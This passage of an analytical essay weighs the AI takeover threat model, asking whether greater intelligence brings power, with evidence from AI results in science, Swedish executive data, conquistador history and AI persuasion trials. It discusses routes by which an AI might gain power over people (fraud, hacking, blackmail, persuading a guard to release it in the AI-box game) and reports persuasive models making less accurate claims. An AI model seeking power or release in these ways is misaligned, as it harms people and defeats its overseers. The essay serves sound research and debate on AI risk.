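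djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post from December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a year. The post also tested the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the idea has no support.

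This is strong evidence that a machine can go far beyond what people have worked out from the same starting points. But the model had learned from centuries of human mathematics, and it failed on most of the problems it tried. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

Results have been similar for calculations in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several answers that the researchers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

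But these problems were well defined, meaning a physicist had already decided what to calculate and which theory to use. Someone who accepts Newton's laws can work out a planet's orbit at a desk, but they need observations to check whether the planet follows it.

### Laboratory science

A simple formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much experiments can slow down a fast thinker:

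largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the time that goes on things other than thinking)

If a biologist spends 60% of a project thinking and 40% waiting for cells to grow, a machine that thinks instantly can finish the project at most two and a half times as fast.

Yudkowsky could reply that a better thinker needs fewer experiments. Suppose that one of 1,024 genes causes a disease in mice, and that biologists can switch off any group of genes at once. Testing the genes one at a time might take about a thousand experiments, but testing half of the remaining genes each time takes only ten. Still, if each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the one before, even a perfect thinker has to wait ten months.

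Scientists' own reports suggest that waiting and testing are becoming a larger part of their work. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concluded that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These findings apply to current AI, and a system much better at judging which hypotheses are worth testing might shrink the backlog.

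Practical skill may be another bottleneck. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks, which suggests that good written advice doesn't easily make up for a lack of lab experience. The trial is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could discover, because the models were more than a year behind those of late 2026 and experienced technicians might have made better use of them.

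A disputed discovery in September 2026 shows how far a machine can get with data other people had collected. Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search added up to about 20,000 hours of work, or roughly ten years for one full-time researcher if an hour of Claude's time counts the same as a person's.

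In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's response that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

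The databases existed only because biologists had sequenced the DNA of many organisms. The search also did not answer the main biological question of what the enzymes did, which nobody knew in early October. A machine might predict their function well from their structure, but someone would still have to test the prediction in a laboratory.

### Testing a machine that knows only the physics of 1911

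Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an experiment that comes close to Yudkowsky's modest claim. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports the proposal.

*The Einstein Test* describes a more general version. Developers first submit the design of their system, and a committee of experts then chooses a past breakthrough. The system gets all the knowledge that led up to the breakthrough and nothing from afterwards. Because the developers don't know in advance which breakthrough the committee will choose, they can't build hints about it into the system.

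Keeping later knowledge out of a test of discovery is hard. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a modern language model had to decide which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence. It chose correctly 87% of the time when it could see the names, and 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers disguised them. Even with disguised names, the model was right every time about Einstein's relativity, because it recognised the algebra. Hiding names therefore isn't enough, and developers have to train a new model on old texts.

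Old texts can contain later additions, such as a modern editor's preface. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such additions that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model that should know nothing about events after 1913 can answer questions about them, some modern text has probably leaked into its training data.

Early trials have used small models. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on about 22 billion words of physics and other text, mostly from before 1900, and gave it experimental results from the period. One of its answers was that light must consist of separate pieces, which is close to an idea Einstein published in 1905. It also produced explanations of particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

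*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) ran a test based on an older scientific revolution, the move from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy. A very small model that had learned only Earth-centred astronomy sometimes produced remarks about a moving Earth, but never a coherent argument for one. The paper suggests that the model was too small to keep an explanation consistent over several sentences. Both trials therefore show little about what a much more capable system could do, and building one is difficult because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model.

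*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes getting around the shortage of old text by putting AI systems in artificial worlds and testing whether they can discover the hidden laws. If systems could do this and also rediscover old theories, but still produced no comparable advance in real physics, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories might be too complicated or people might be unable to test them.

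A machine that passed the 1911 test would show that Yudkowsky's modest claim is true of at least one great theory. But it would have had much more to work with than three frames of an apple, including Maxwell's equations, special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and the drift in Mercury's orbit. The examiners would also have picked a problem they knew someone could solve with that material. They probably wouldn't ask the machine to predict the muon, a heavy relative of the electron that physicists found in cosmic rays in 1936, because nothing known in 1911 pointed to it.

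## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

A machine could work out the laws of physics and still have no power over people. The founding communities' threat model therefore also depends on the assumption that ability brings power. Yudkowsky defended this assumption in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, a short essay about the rise of the human species.

Yudkowsky writes that five million years ago, predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. The ancestors of humans had none of these. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies could not get hot enough to melt metal. Anyone watching them would have thought it absurd that their descendants might change DNA or set off a nuclear explosion. He attributes human success to about three pounds of grey tissue in the skull. He then challenges the reader to explain why an AI would need a robot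 body to do anything interesting over the internet.

Introductions to AI risk often build on this story. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. So a mind more intelligent than humans would dominate humans.

### From a species to one machine

In the second premise, "humans" means a whole species with everything it has inherited from earlier generations, but the more intelligent mind in the conclusion may be a single machine. Yudkowsky takes the same step when he writes that people's power to go to the Moon, cure smallpox and manufacture computers "resides only a few centimeters behind their own eyes". But nobody has that power alone. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, using mathematics and metallurgy that others had developed over centuries.

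Human brains have probably changed little in the past 50,000 years, and for most of that time people had no metal, writing or farms. Better brains therefore can't explain why people reached the Moon in 1969 and not before, though they may well explain why humans built up knowledge over generations while chimpanzees built up very little. So intelligence could have been necessary for human dominance without being enough for it.

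*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) attributes human power to mental abilities combined with a culture and technology that each generation inherits and adds to, and describes that power as collective. This premise is much easier to defend, but it leaves open what one clever machine could do by itself.

The same step from species to individual weakens Yudkowsky's replies to three common objections. To the objection that success takes charisma as well as intelligence, he replies that charisma comes from the brain too, not the kidneys. To the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that guns didn't grow on trees. When people ask where an AI would get money, he replies that humans imagined money into existence. The last two replies explain how a species came to have guns and money, but a machine switched on today would enter a world where other people already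 own them.

Yudkowsky complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. He wanted them to think of any human being instead, and he did not base this argument on reverence for genius. Still, crediting one brain with a species' achievements is a lot like crediting one famous scientist with a field's achievements. Readers who already credit scientists this way may be less likely to notice when someone credits a brain the same way.

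### A stone-age genius and an average American

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes the fullest objection to the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power. It compares Alice, a stone-age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of the twenty-first century. Fetching water could take Alice most of a day, whereas Bob can have imported drinks delivered to his door and can buy furniture or look up information just as easily. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own.

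Bob also benefits from better coordination. For Alice, coordination might at most mean several tribes meeting occasionally to trade, while Bob has banks and instant messages. Grace also argued that geniuses in Bob's society live much like everyone else. She concluded that a machine with only one human's intelligence, and none of the benefits of society, should do about as well as Alice. Cegłowski had made a similar point in his talk on Idle Words, guessing that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if stranded on a desert island.

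Grace then asked what a mind somewhat better than any human could add. Someone twice as clever as everyone else doesn't get technology twice as good, because any one person's contribution to it is tiny. But they can buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses.

Grace's example was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, and von Neumann "did not reduce it to an afternoon". Grace thought that some individuals may have saved the project a great deal of work, but that they were more likely to be the people running it than the scientists.

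The comparison slightly overstates how many people the machine would have to match, because most of those workers built and ran factories instead of doing physics. A machine that replaced only the scientists would have to match a few thousand people, but it would still need the factories to turn ore into plutonium.

Grace allowed an exception for work that depends on the few most capable people. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but none can solve one of difficulty 10, then human society can't either. The first machine to solve one has overtaken everybody, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. AI's solutions to famous open problems in 2026 are examples. Taking control of a country looks more like the Manhattan Project, which needed the work of many people, although parts of it, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, might need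 only one very good idea.

She also conceded that an AI would not start in Alice's position, since it can read much of what Bob's society has written down. Her best guess was that AI systems will easily do better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with each other. They might therefore be better placed to compete with humans than the argument from individual intelligence suggests, in which case correcting the argument "makes little difference" to its conclusion.

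Grace still saw two obstacles. Some knowledge isn't on the internet, because people pass it on by copying each other or build it into things like factories. And a person's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them president. People may not do any of this for an AI. If a company sells an AI's work, its owners receive the money and its customers the results, so the AI may gain very little.

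Her objection is strongest against scenarios in which a few systems somewhat more capable than people suddenly take over. She accepted that AI systems could probably take over if together they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

### When the claim is true by definition

If "intelligence" means whatever enables someone to get what they want, then greater intelligence brings greater power by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalled telling someone that intelligence is "the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains". The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin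 was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

One can instead define intelligence as skill at abstract reasoning. The claim that it brings power then says something about the world, but it is far from obvious. As Patel put it, the physicists are not running the world. An argument can look sound if it switches between the two definitions halfway through:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | "Intelligence brings power" | "An AI that excels at mathematics and programming is highly intelligent" |
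|---|---|---|
| Success at achieving goals | True by definition | Unknown until we see whether it gets its way |
| Skill at abstract reasoning | Needs evidence | True by definition |

Yudkowsky's reply about charisma moves towards the first definition. If charisma counts as intelligence because it happens in the brain, then so do courage and ruthlessness, and nearly every cause of personal success becomes a form of intelligence. That is a legitimate way to use the word, but then proving theorems doesn't show that a machine has the kinds of intelligence that make a politician successful.

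A better definition of intelligence would compare what people achieve from the same starting position, as in chess, where both players begin with the same pieces. The more intelligent person would be the one who achieves more. Stalin would no longer automatically rank first, because his army and secret police gave him an advantage. Under this definition, it is plausible that intelligence brings power, but only between rivals who start out equal.

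Patel himself thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

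He doesn't deny that a machine could have a politician's skills and drives, but he argues that developers currently train AI mainly for tasks like programming, which have little to do with power. One of his readers asked whether Trump would be more effective with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. These questions suggest that intelligence is one of many things that contribute to power.

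*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, offers another answer to Patel, which is that powerful people hire physicists because they can't do much to raise their own intelligence. An AI could also hire people, as well as other AIs. This is true, but it also shows that those who hire the physicists usually give the orders. In 1954 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He lost his influence over nuclear policy, though he knew as much physics as before.

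### Capability and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to drop intelligence from the discussion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that people should think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. A reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes their view that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters for AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think humans have this power because of technology, and that people with AI tools will remain a match for AI.

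A later guide on the AI as Normal Technology website describes a long causal chain between increases in AI capability and their effects on society, in which benefits and harms arise only when people deploy a system. For instance, a company might build a program that could run a power station better than any engineer, but the station's owners might refuse to connect it. The program's power therefore depends on the owners as well as on its own capability.

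Their definition of power, however, leaves out power over other people. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) explains that political philosophers distinguish "power to" do something from "power over" somebody. A surgeon, for example, has the power to remove an appendix but has no power over patients who stay at home. The ability to modify one's environment is "power to". Some philosophers define "power to" so broadly that it just means ability, which again makes "ability brings power" true by definition. But the threat model is about power over people, which is a relation between two parties and can change when either of them does.

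Power to do things can still lead to power over people. Someone who can make a deadly virus can use it to threaten people who never agreed to obey them. So a gap between capability and power does not guarantee safety.

Critics have also attacked the idea that people with AI tools will keep up with independent machines. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to chess, where teams of a human and a computer beat the best computers until around 2013, when the human stopped being useful. Grace had already given a reason to expect tools to help more with big decisions. A person who can multiply quickly in their head has an advantage over someone with a calculator when buying groceries, but not when choosing a mortgage, because a mortgage is important enough to get the calculator out. That defence works only while the human still adds something or the tool can do what the independent machine does.

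Even in chess, humans have lost only the ability to improve the program's moves. The program can beat any team that includes a person, but its owner can still close it and play something else. Owners of AI systems may not feel free to shut them down when they have competitors. dkalish argues in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the profit motive and a race between the United States and China will speed up the adoption of AI. If so, people may give capable systems a great deal of power without being outwitted.

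AI Futures Project answers this question mainly by defending the concept of intelligence. It argues that nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and you can't predict much about either of them without knowing this. Both claims seem right. But Mozart also spent years taking orders from the Archbishop of Salzburg, who was not a genius but had authority over him through his office.

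### Power that other people grant

The archbishop's power was granted power, because it depended on other people obeying him. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a LessWrong essay, calls the most important kind "keyholder" power. People gain it by filling the world with locks to which they hold the key. A rich person's bank, for example, responds to a password, signature or identity document. These keys belong to one person, but they have value only because of how other people have arranged the world.

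The essayist borrows the idea of privilege escalation from computer security. An attacker with an ordinary user's account may find a flaw that gives them an administrator's rights. Intelligence, on this view, is the ability to gain privileges that nobody meant to give you. But the essayist doubts that intelligence is the main thing that determines how quickly power grows. To a first approximation, power grows in proportion to the power you already have:

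growth in power each year = growth rate × power already held

Grace knew of no reason to expect that a more intelligent party would eventually overtake one with more resources. The formula shows when it would. Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of its rival's resources, and the rival's resources grow by 5% a year. If the AI's resources grow by 10% a year, it needs about 150 years to catch up. If they double every year, it needs about 11 years. The outcome depends on how much intelligence raises the growth rate, and on whether the rival leaves the AI alone in the meantime.

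The essayist thinks that a sufficiently superior intelligence could skip this slow growth, perhaps by inventing nanotechnology and seizing the planet's surface. But the essayist also gives a reason to doubt the comparison with other species. When humans rose to dominance, there were no banks, passwords or property laws to get past. A superintelligence would face all of these, and gaining power may become harder as people secure more of the world.

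Safeguards can also make power easier to steal. Nobody can take a lion's teeth and use them, but a bank's computer will accept the right password from anyone. A president's authority is harder to steal because millions of people know who the president is. How much intelligence helps a newcomer therefore depends a lot on how the thing it wants is protected.

The essayist ends by suggesting that both sides of the debate may misjudge the importance of power granted by others. World leaders know better than anyone how much depends on such power, and they have rarely seen clever people get around the lack of it. They may therefore overrate its importance when they think about a mind far beyond the human range. Rationalists may underrate it because they are often self-taught outsiders, whom the essayist describes as obsessed with succeeding "through sheer grit and genius".

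This fits Yudkowsky, who had no formal position when he began and whose influence came largely from his writing. But the essayist has no data on either group, and the founding communities depended on granted power too. Martin funded Bostrom's institute, and Oxford's name gave it a standing that a mailing list didn't have.

### The cat and the emus

Cegłowski used examples with animals to argue that intelligence often fails to bring control. Stephen Hawking, he said, could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, however much he thought about its behaviour. He acknowledged that this might seem unfair because Hawking was disabled, but pointed out that an AI on a server has no body at all. Einstein had a working body, but he would have had to use force, and the cat might have resisted successfully. To show that organised groups can fail too, he cited the Australian soldiers who set out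 with machine guns in the 1930s to kill emus that were damaging farms. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up.

MIRI replied that Hawking could have hired someone to catch the cat. With an internet connection, an AI could trade shares, email employees, telephone people and rent computers. It would also deal with humans, who act on abstract ideas and can be easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than a cat. Einstein wouldn't have needed force if he'd had time to train the cat with rewards.

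The example of hiring somebody is a good answer to the claim that a mind without a body is helpless. But hiring takes money and a working bank account, so the example assumes power that others have already granted. An AI without them would first have to earn, borrow or steal them. The example also can't show how easily a machine could persuade people to help, which would have to be tested by experiment.

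Discussing the emus, MIRI argued that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. They have also developed genetically modified mosquitoes whose offspring are all male, which could wipe out a species by leaving it with too few females. The emus' later history supports MIRI's argument. Australia went on to pay bounties for dead emus, and hunters claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

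These victories took many people and, in the case of the mosquitoes, generations of biological research, so they are again victories of a society over a species. MIRI answers that a rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins working together, which replaces the single mind in the argument with a group. Grace's example of elephants and gnats is also harder to dismiss than the emus. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats and have encountered them repeatedly for millions of years, but have never gained any control over them. Elephants don't accumulate technology, which suggests that the more intelligent side wins repeated encounters mainly when it can store what it learns.

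### A version of the premise that survives

The claim that any mind more intelligent than every human could overpower humanity is too strong. Its main evidence is the success of the human species, which depended on knowledge and cooperation as well as intelligence. MIRI's milder proposition, that more computational ability leads to more power when other things are equal, is easy to accept but isn't enough to support the threat model, because an AI starts out with no property, vote or legal rights, and it runs in a building that somebody else owns.

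A more useful premise, between these two, is that AI systems could overpower people if they were better than organised human groups, with all their tools, at the things that decide the conflict, and if they had or could get the means to act. The first condition rules out contests where extra intelligence doesn't help, such as noughts and crosses, in which a superintelligence can't beat a careful child. The systems could meet the second condition if people gave them money and access, or if they earned these or took them by fraud or hacking.

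This premise doesn't require any special view of genius, and even a reader who thinks Einstein would have achieved nothing without his predecessors can accept it. It also applies more readily to Bostrom's superintelligence than to Good's machine. Good's machine only has to surpass individuals, so it might still be no match for a government. How dangerous it was at first would depend heavily on what its owners had connected it to.

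## What people and persuasion trials show about ability and power

If ability brings power, powerful people should be unusually able. Sweden is a good place to check this because for decades its army tested almost every young man at about 18. The men took written tests of reasoning, vocabulary, and spatial and technical understanding, and psychologists interviewed them to judge qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Researchers have since linked these scores to the men's careers, so they can compare the scores of chief executives with those of other men.

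### Swedish chief executives, politicians and top earners

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on cognitive ability and 92% on the interview, and was taller than 74%. On a measure combining all three traits, he was in the top 5%.

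That still leaves more than 60,000 men with a better combination of traits. Some of them preferred medicine or academic work, but many went into management. Those who stayed in lower managerial jobs outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one. The three traits also explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive. Ability seems to help a man become a candidate for the top job but to have much less influence on which candidate gets it.

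When Yudkowsky met a roomful of chief executives, he thought they were smarter than most people and noticed that the men were tall. The Swedish data fit both impressions. In predicting who became a chief executive, an extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. The interview score was a better predictor than either height or cognitive ability.

Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test and members of parliament about 0.84, or roughly 10 and 13 IQ points. Elected politicians' lead over their own siblings was 70% as large as their lead over the population, so a privileged upbringing can't explain most of the gap. But medical doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the groups compared, followed by academic economists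 and political scientists. Those academics had some of the lowest leadership scores.

The link between cognitive ability and pay may weaken among high earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared 59,000 Swedish men's test scores with their later pay. Ability and pay rose together up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* disputes this plateau and reports that the relationship gets steeper near the top.

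These studies also can't show whether genius brings power. The army marked its tests on a nine-point scale and gave the top mark to the best 4%, so a conscript who just made the top 4% would get the same mark as someone like John von Neumann.

### Terman's subjects and mathematically precocious youth

Two American studies followed people with much higher scores. As adults, the more than 1,500 children in Terman's study were far more likely than others their age to have degrees and professional jobs. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who had missed the cut-off, Shockley and the physicist Luis Alvarez, later did. Critics often repeat this, but Nobel Prizes are so rare that even a very gifted group of 1,500 would probably win none.

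Terman and his colleague Melita Oden made a more useful comparison in the 1940s, between the most and least successful men in the group. The two sets of men had differed little in childhood IQ but differed more in persistence, self-confidence and family background. Terman and Oden concluded that "intellect and achievement are far from perfectly correlated". This comparison is also flawed because Terman gave some subjects advice and references, which may have exaggerated how well high scorers would have done on their own.

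The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in the early 1970s, when the psychologist Julian Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT. In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 participants who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About four decades after the test, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies, both many times the rates in the general population. The participants held 681 patents between them. Even within the top 1%, those with higher scores later earned more doctorates and patents, so the benefits of ability did not stop at some threshold.

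This suggests that extra ability remains useful even at high levels, but the evidence comes mainly from research and invention, where success doesn't depend on other people obeying you. Slightly more than 2% of these people ended up running a well-known company, though many of the others probably never wanted to.

### What a correlation of 0.3 implies

Suppose that ability and power correlate at 0.3, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the average. If both follow a bell curve, the most likely ability of a powerful person is:

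expected ability = correlation × power

A person with one-in-a-million power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. Their expected ability is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4 standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 121, which about one person in thirteen reaches. Individuals vary widely around this figure, so very powerful people will range from quite ordinary to brilliant.

The Swedish results suggest that a correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable guess, though income is only a rough measure of power. The median head of a large company earns more than 99.9% of people, which puts him about 3.1 standard deviations above average in income. He is about 0.95 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, and dividing 0.95 by 3.1 gives about 0.3. The combined measure of all three traits gives about 0.5, but the researchers had weighted the traits by how well they predicted who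 became a chief executive. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between cognitive scores and earnings after adjusting earnings for age, education and type of work. With that figure, the one-in-a-million person would be only 0.8 standard deviations above average in ability.

The formula also works in reverse, to estimate power from ability. A one-in-a-million genius should be only about 1.4 standard deviations above average in power, far less than ruling the world would require.

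### Whether people differ too little to tell us

Someone who expects superintelligence to be powerful can reply that people are too similar for these studies to matter. Yudkowsky's preferred diagram of intelligence puts everyone from the village idiot to Einstein within a short stretch of the line. A correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. For instance, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but any professional team would beat a team of six-year-olds.

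The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If each standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 standard deviations of power, a mind would need to be about 16 standard deviations above average (4.75 ÷ 0.3) to reach, by ability alone, the level of power held by one person in a million. A machine might be that able, though no human has come close.

This calculation makes three large assumptions. The first is that the benefits of ability continue at the same rate far outside the human range, but researchers disagree about whether they do even among Swedish high earners. The second is that a distance of 16 standard deviations means something for a nonhuman mind. The third is that the machine is average in every other respect, but a new AI system has no money, citizenship or political connections.

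The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that AI would win through superior strategy, or "3-dimensional chess". The careers of Swedish executives are consistent with this view, since companies could presumably find cleverer men if strategic brilliance were worth more to them. This evidence is limited, though, because the companies could only choose among humans.

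Researchers could test the reply more directly by giving AI systems of different ability the same money, contacts and opponents, and recording how often each achieved its goals in negotiations or in running a small business. They could then keep the system the same and vary its resources. The Swedish data would be a poor guide to superintelligence if the benefits of ability kept growing after the systems had passed the best human competitors. If the benefits levelled off, the reply would be much less convincing.

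### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later founded AI Futures Project, argued that a takeover doesn't require overwhelming resources at the start. He cited three historical cases in which a few people overpowered a great many. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean within a few years.

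Disease helped the Spanish in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor. An epidemic may also have killed the previous Inca emperor, whose death led to the civil war that had just ended when Pizarro arrived. But disease can't explain Afonso's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same illnesses as Europeans.

All three men had allies. Local peoples made up most of Cortés's army, perhaps 98%, and many had been fighting the Aztecs long before he came. All three also had better weapons. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that steel armour had helped Cortés most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but he gave this exact ranking only a 20% chance of being right. After reading several histories, he said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion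 had not changed.

Pánfilo de Narváez, another Spaniard, had the same weapons and immunity as Cortés, so comparing the two helps show how much skill mattered. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a much larger force than Cortés could field. Cortés bribed some of Narváez's men, attacked at night and persuaded most of the survivors to join him. Eight years later Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom only four survived. Leadership very likely made a difference, though Narváez may also have been unlucky.

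Kokotajlo chose three successes, and a fair count would include failures such as Narváez's expedition and Afonso's own attack on Aden in 1513. But one success is enough to show that a small group of newcomers can win. The cases do not show that greater intelligence brings victory, since there is no reason to think the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs. Cortés's most valuable skill was getting other people to fight for him. A machine might be able to do the same without being superintelligent if it found people who already wanted a powerful ally.

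### What makes conversational AI persuasive

Yudkowsky tried to show that a machine could gain power by persuading people. In 2002 he began playing a game in which he played an AI locked inside a computer and a volunteer played a guard who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky persuaded the guard to let him out in three of his five games, but he kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the guards or whether it would work on a real guard.

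Researchers have since run much larger trials with real AI systems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation averaging about nine minutes. The researchers then compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

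Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.59 percentage points of opinion change. Among the AI companies' own finished models, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were thought to be the same size and differed only in post-training, the training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it information about the listener added less than half a point.

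One result fits especially poorly with the idea that persuasion depends on general intelligence. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose a small open model's replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older version of GPT-4o.

The successful methods all made the models produce more factual claims. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The claims were also often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a side effect of producing so many claims.

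Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, attribute more of AI's persuasiveness to general capability. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven recent models. In the first, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Earlier work had found no such gap for an older model, and they concluded that recent gains in capability explained the change.

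Their own results give some reasons for doubt. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad exam of expert knowledge. Anthropic's Claude models came first in both experiments, which suggests that each company's training methods matter. The instruction to use facts helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. A chatbot can also do things in a conversation that a video of up to a minute can't, such as answer objections.

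### AI against expert persuaders

At the end of 2025, it was still unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between the two, though it had few studies to combine.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set AI against much stronger opponents. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still beat them. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, and lost again. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write messages of about the same length as the debaters' and at about the same speed:

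| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. So the unrestricted AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write in the time, not from arguments no human could have thought of.

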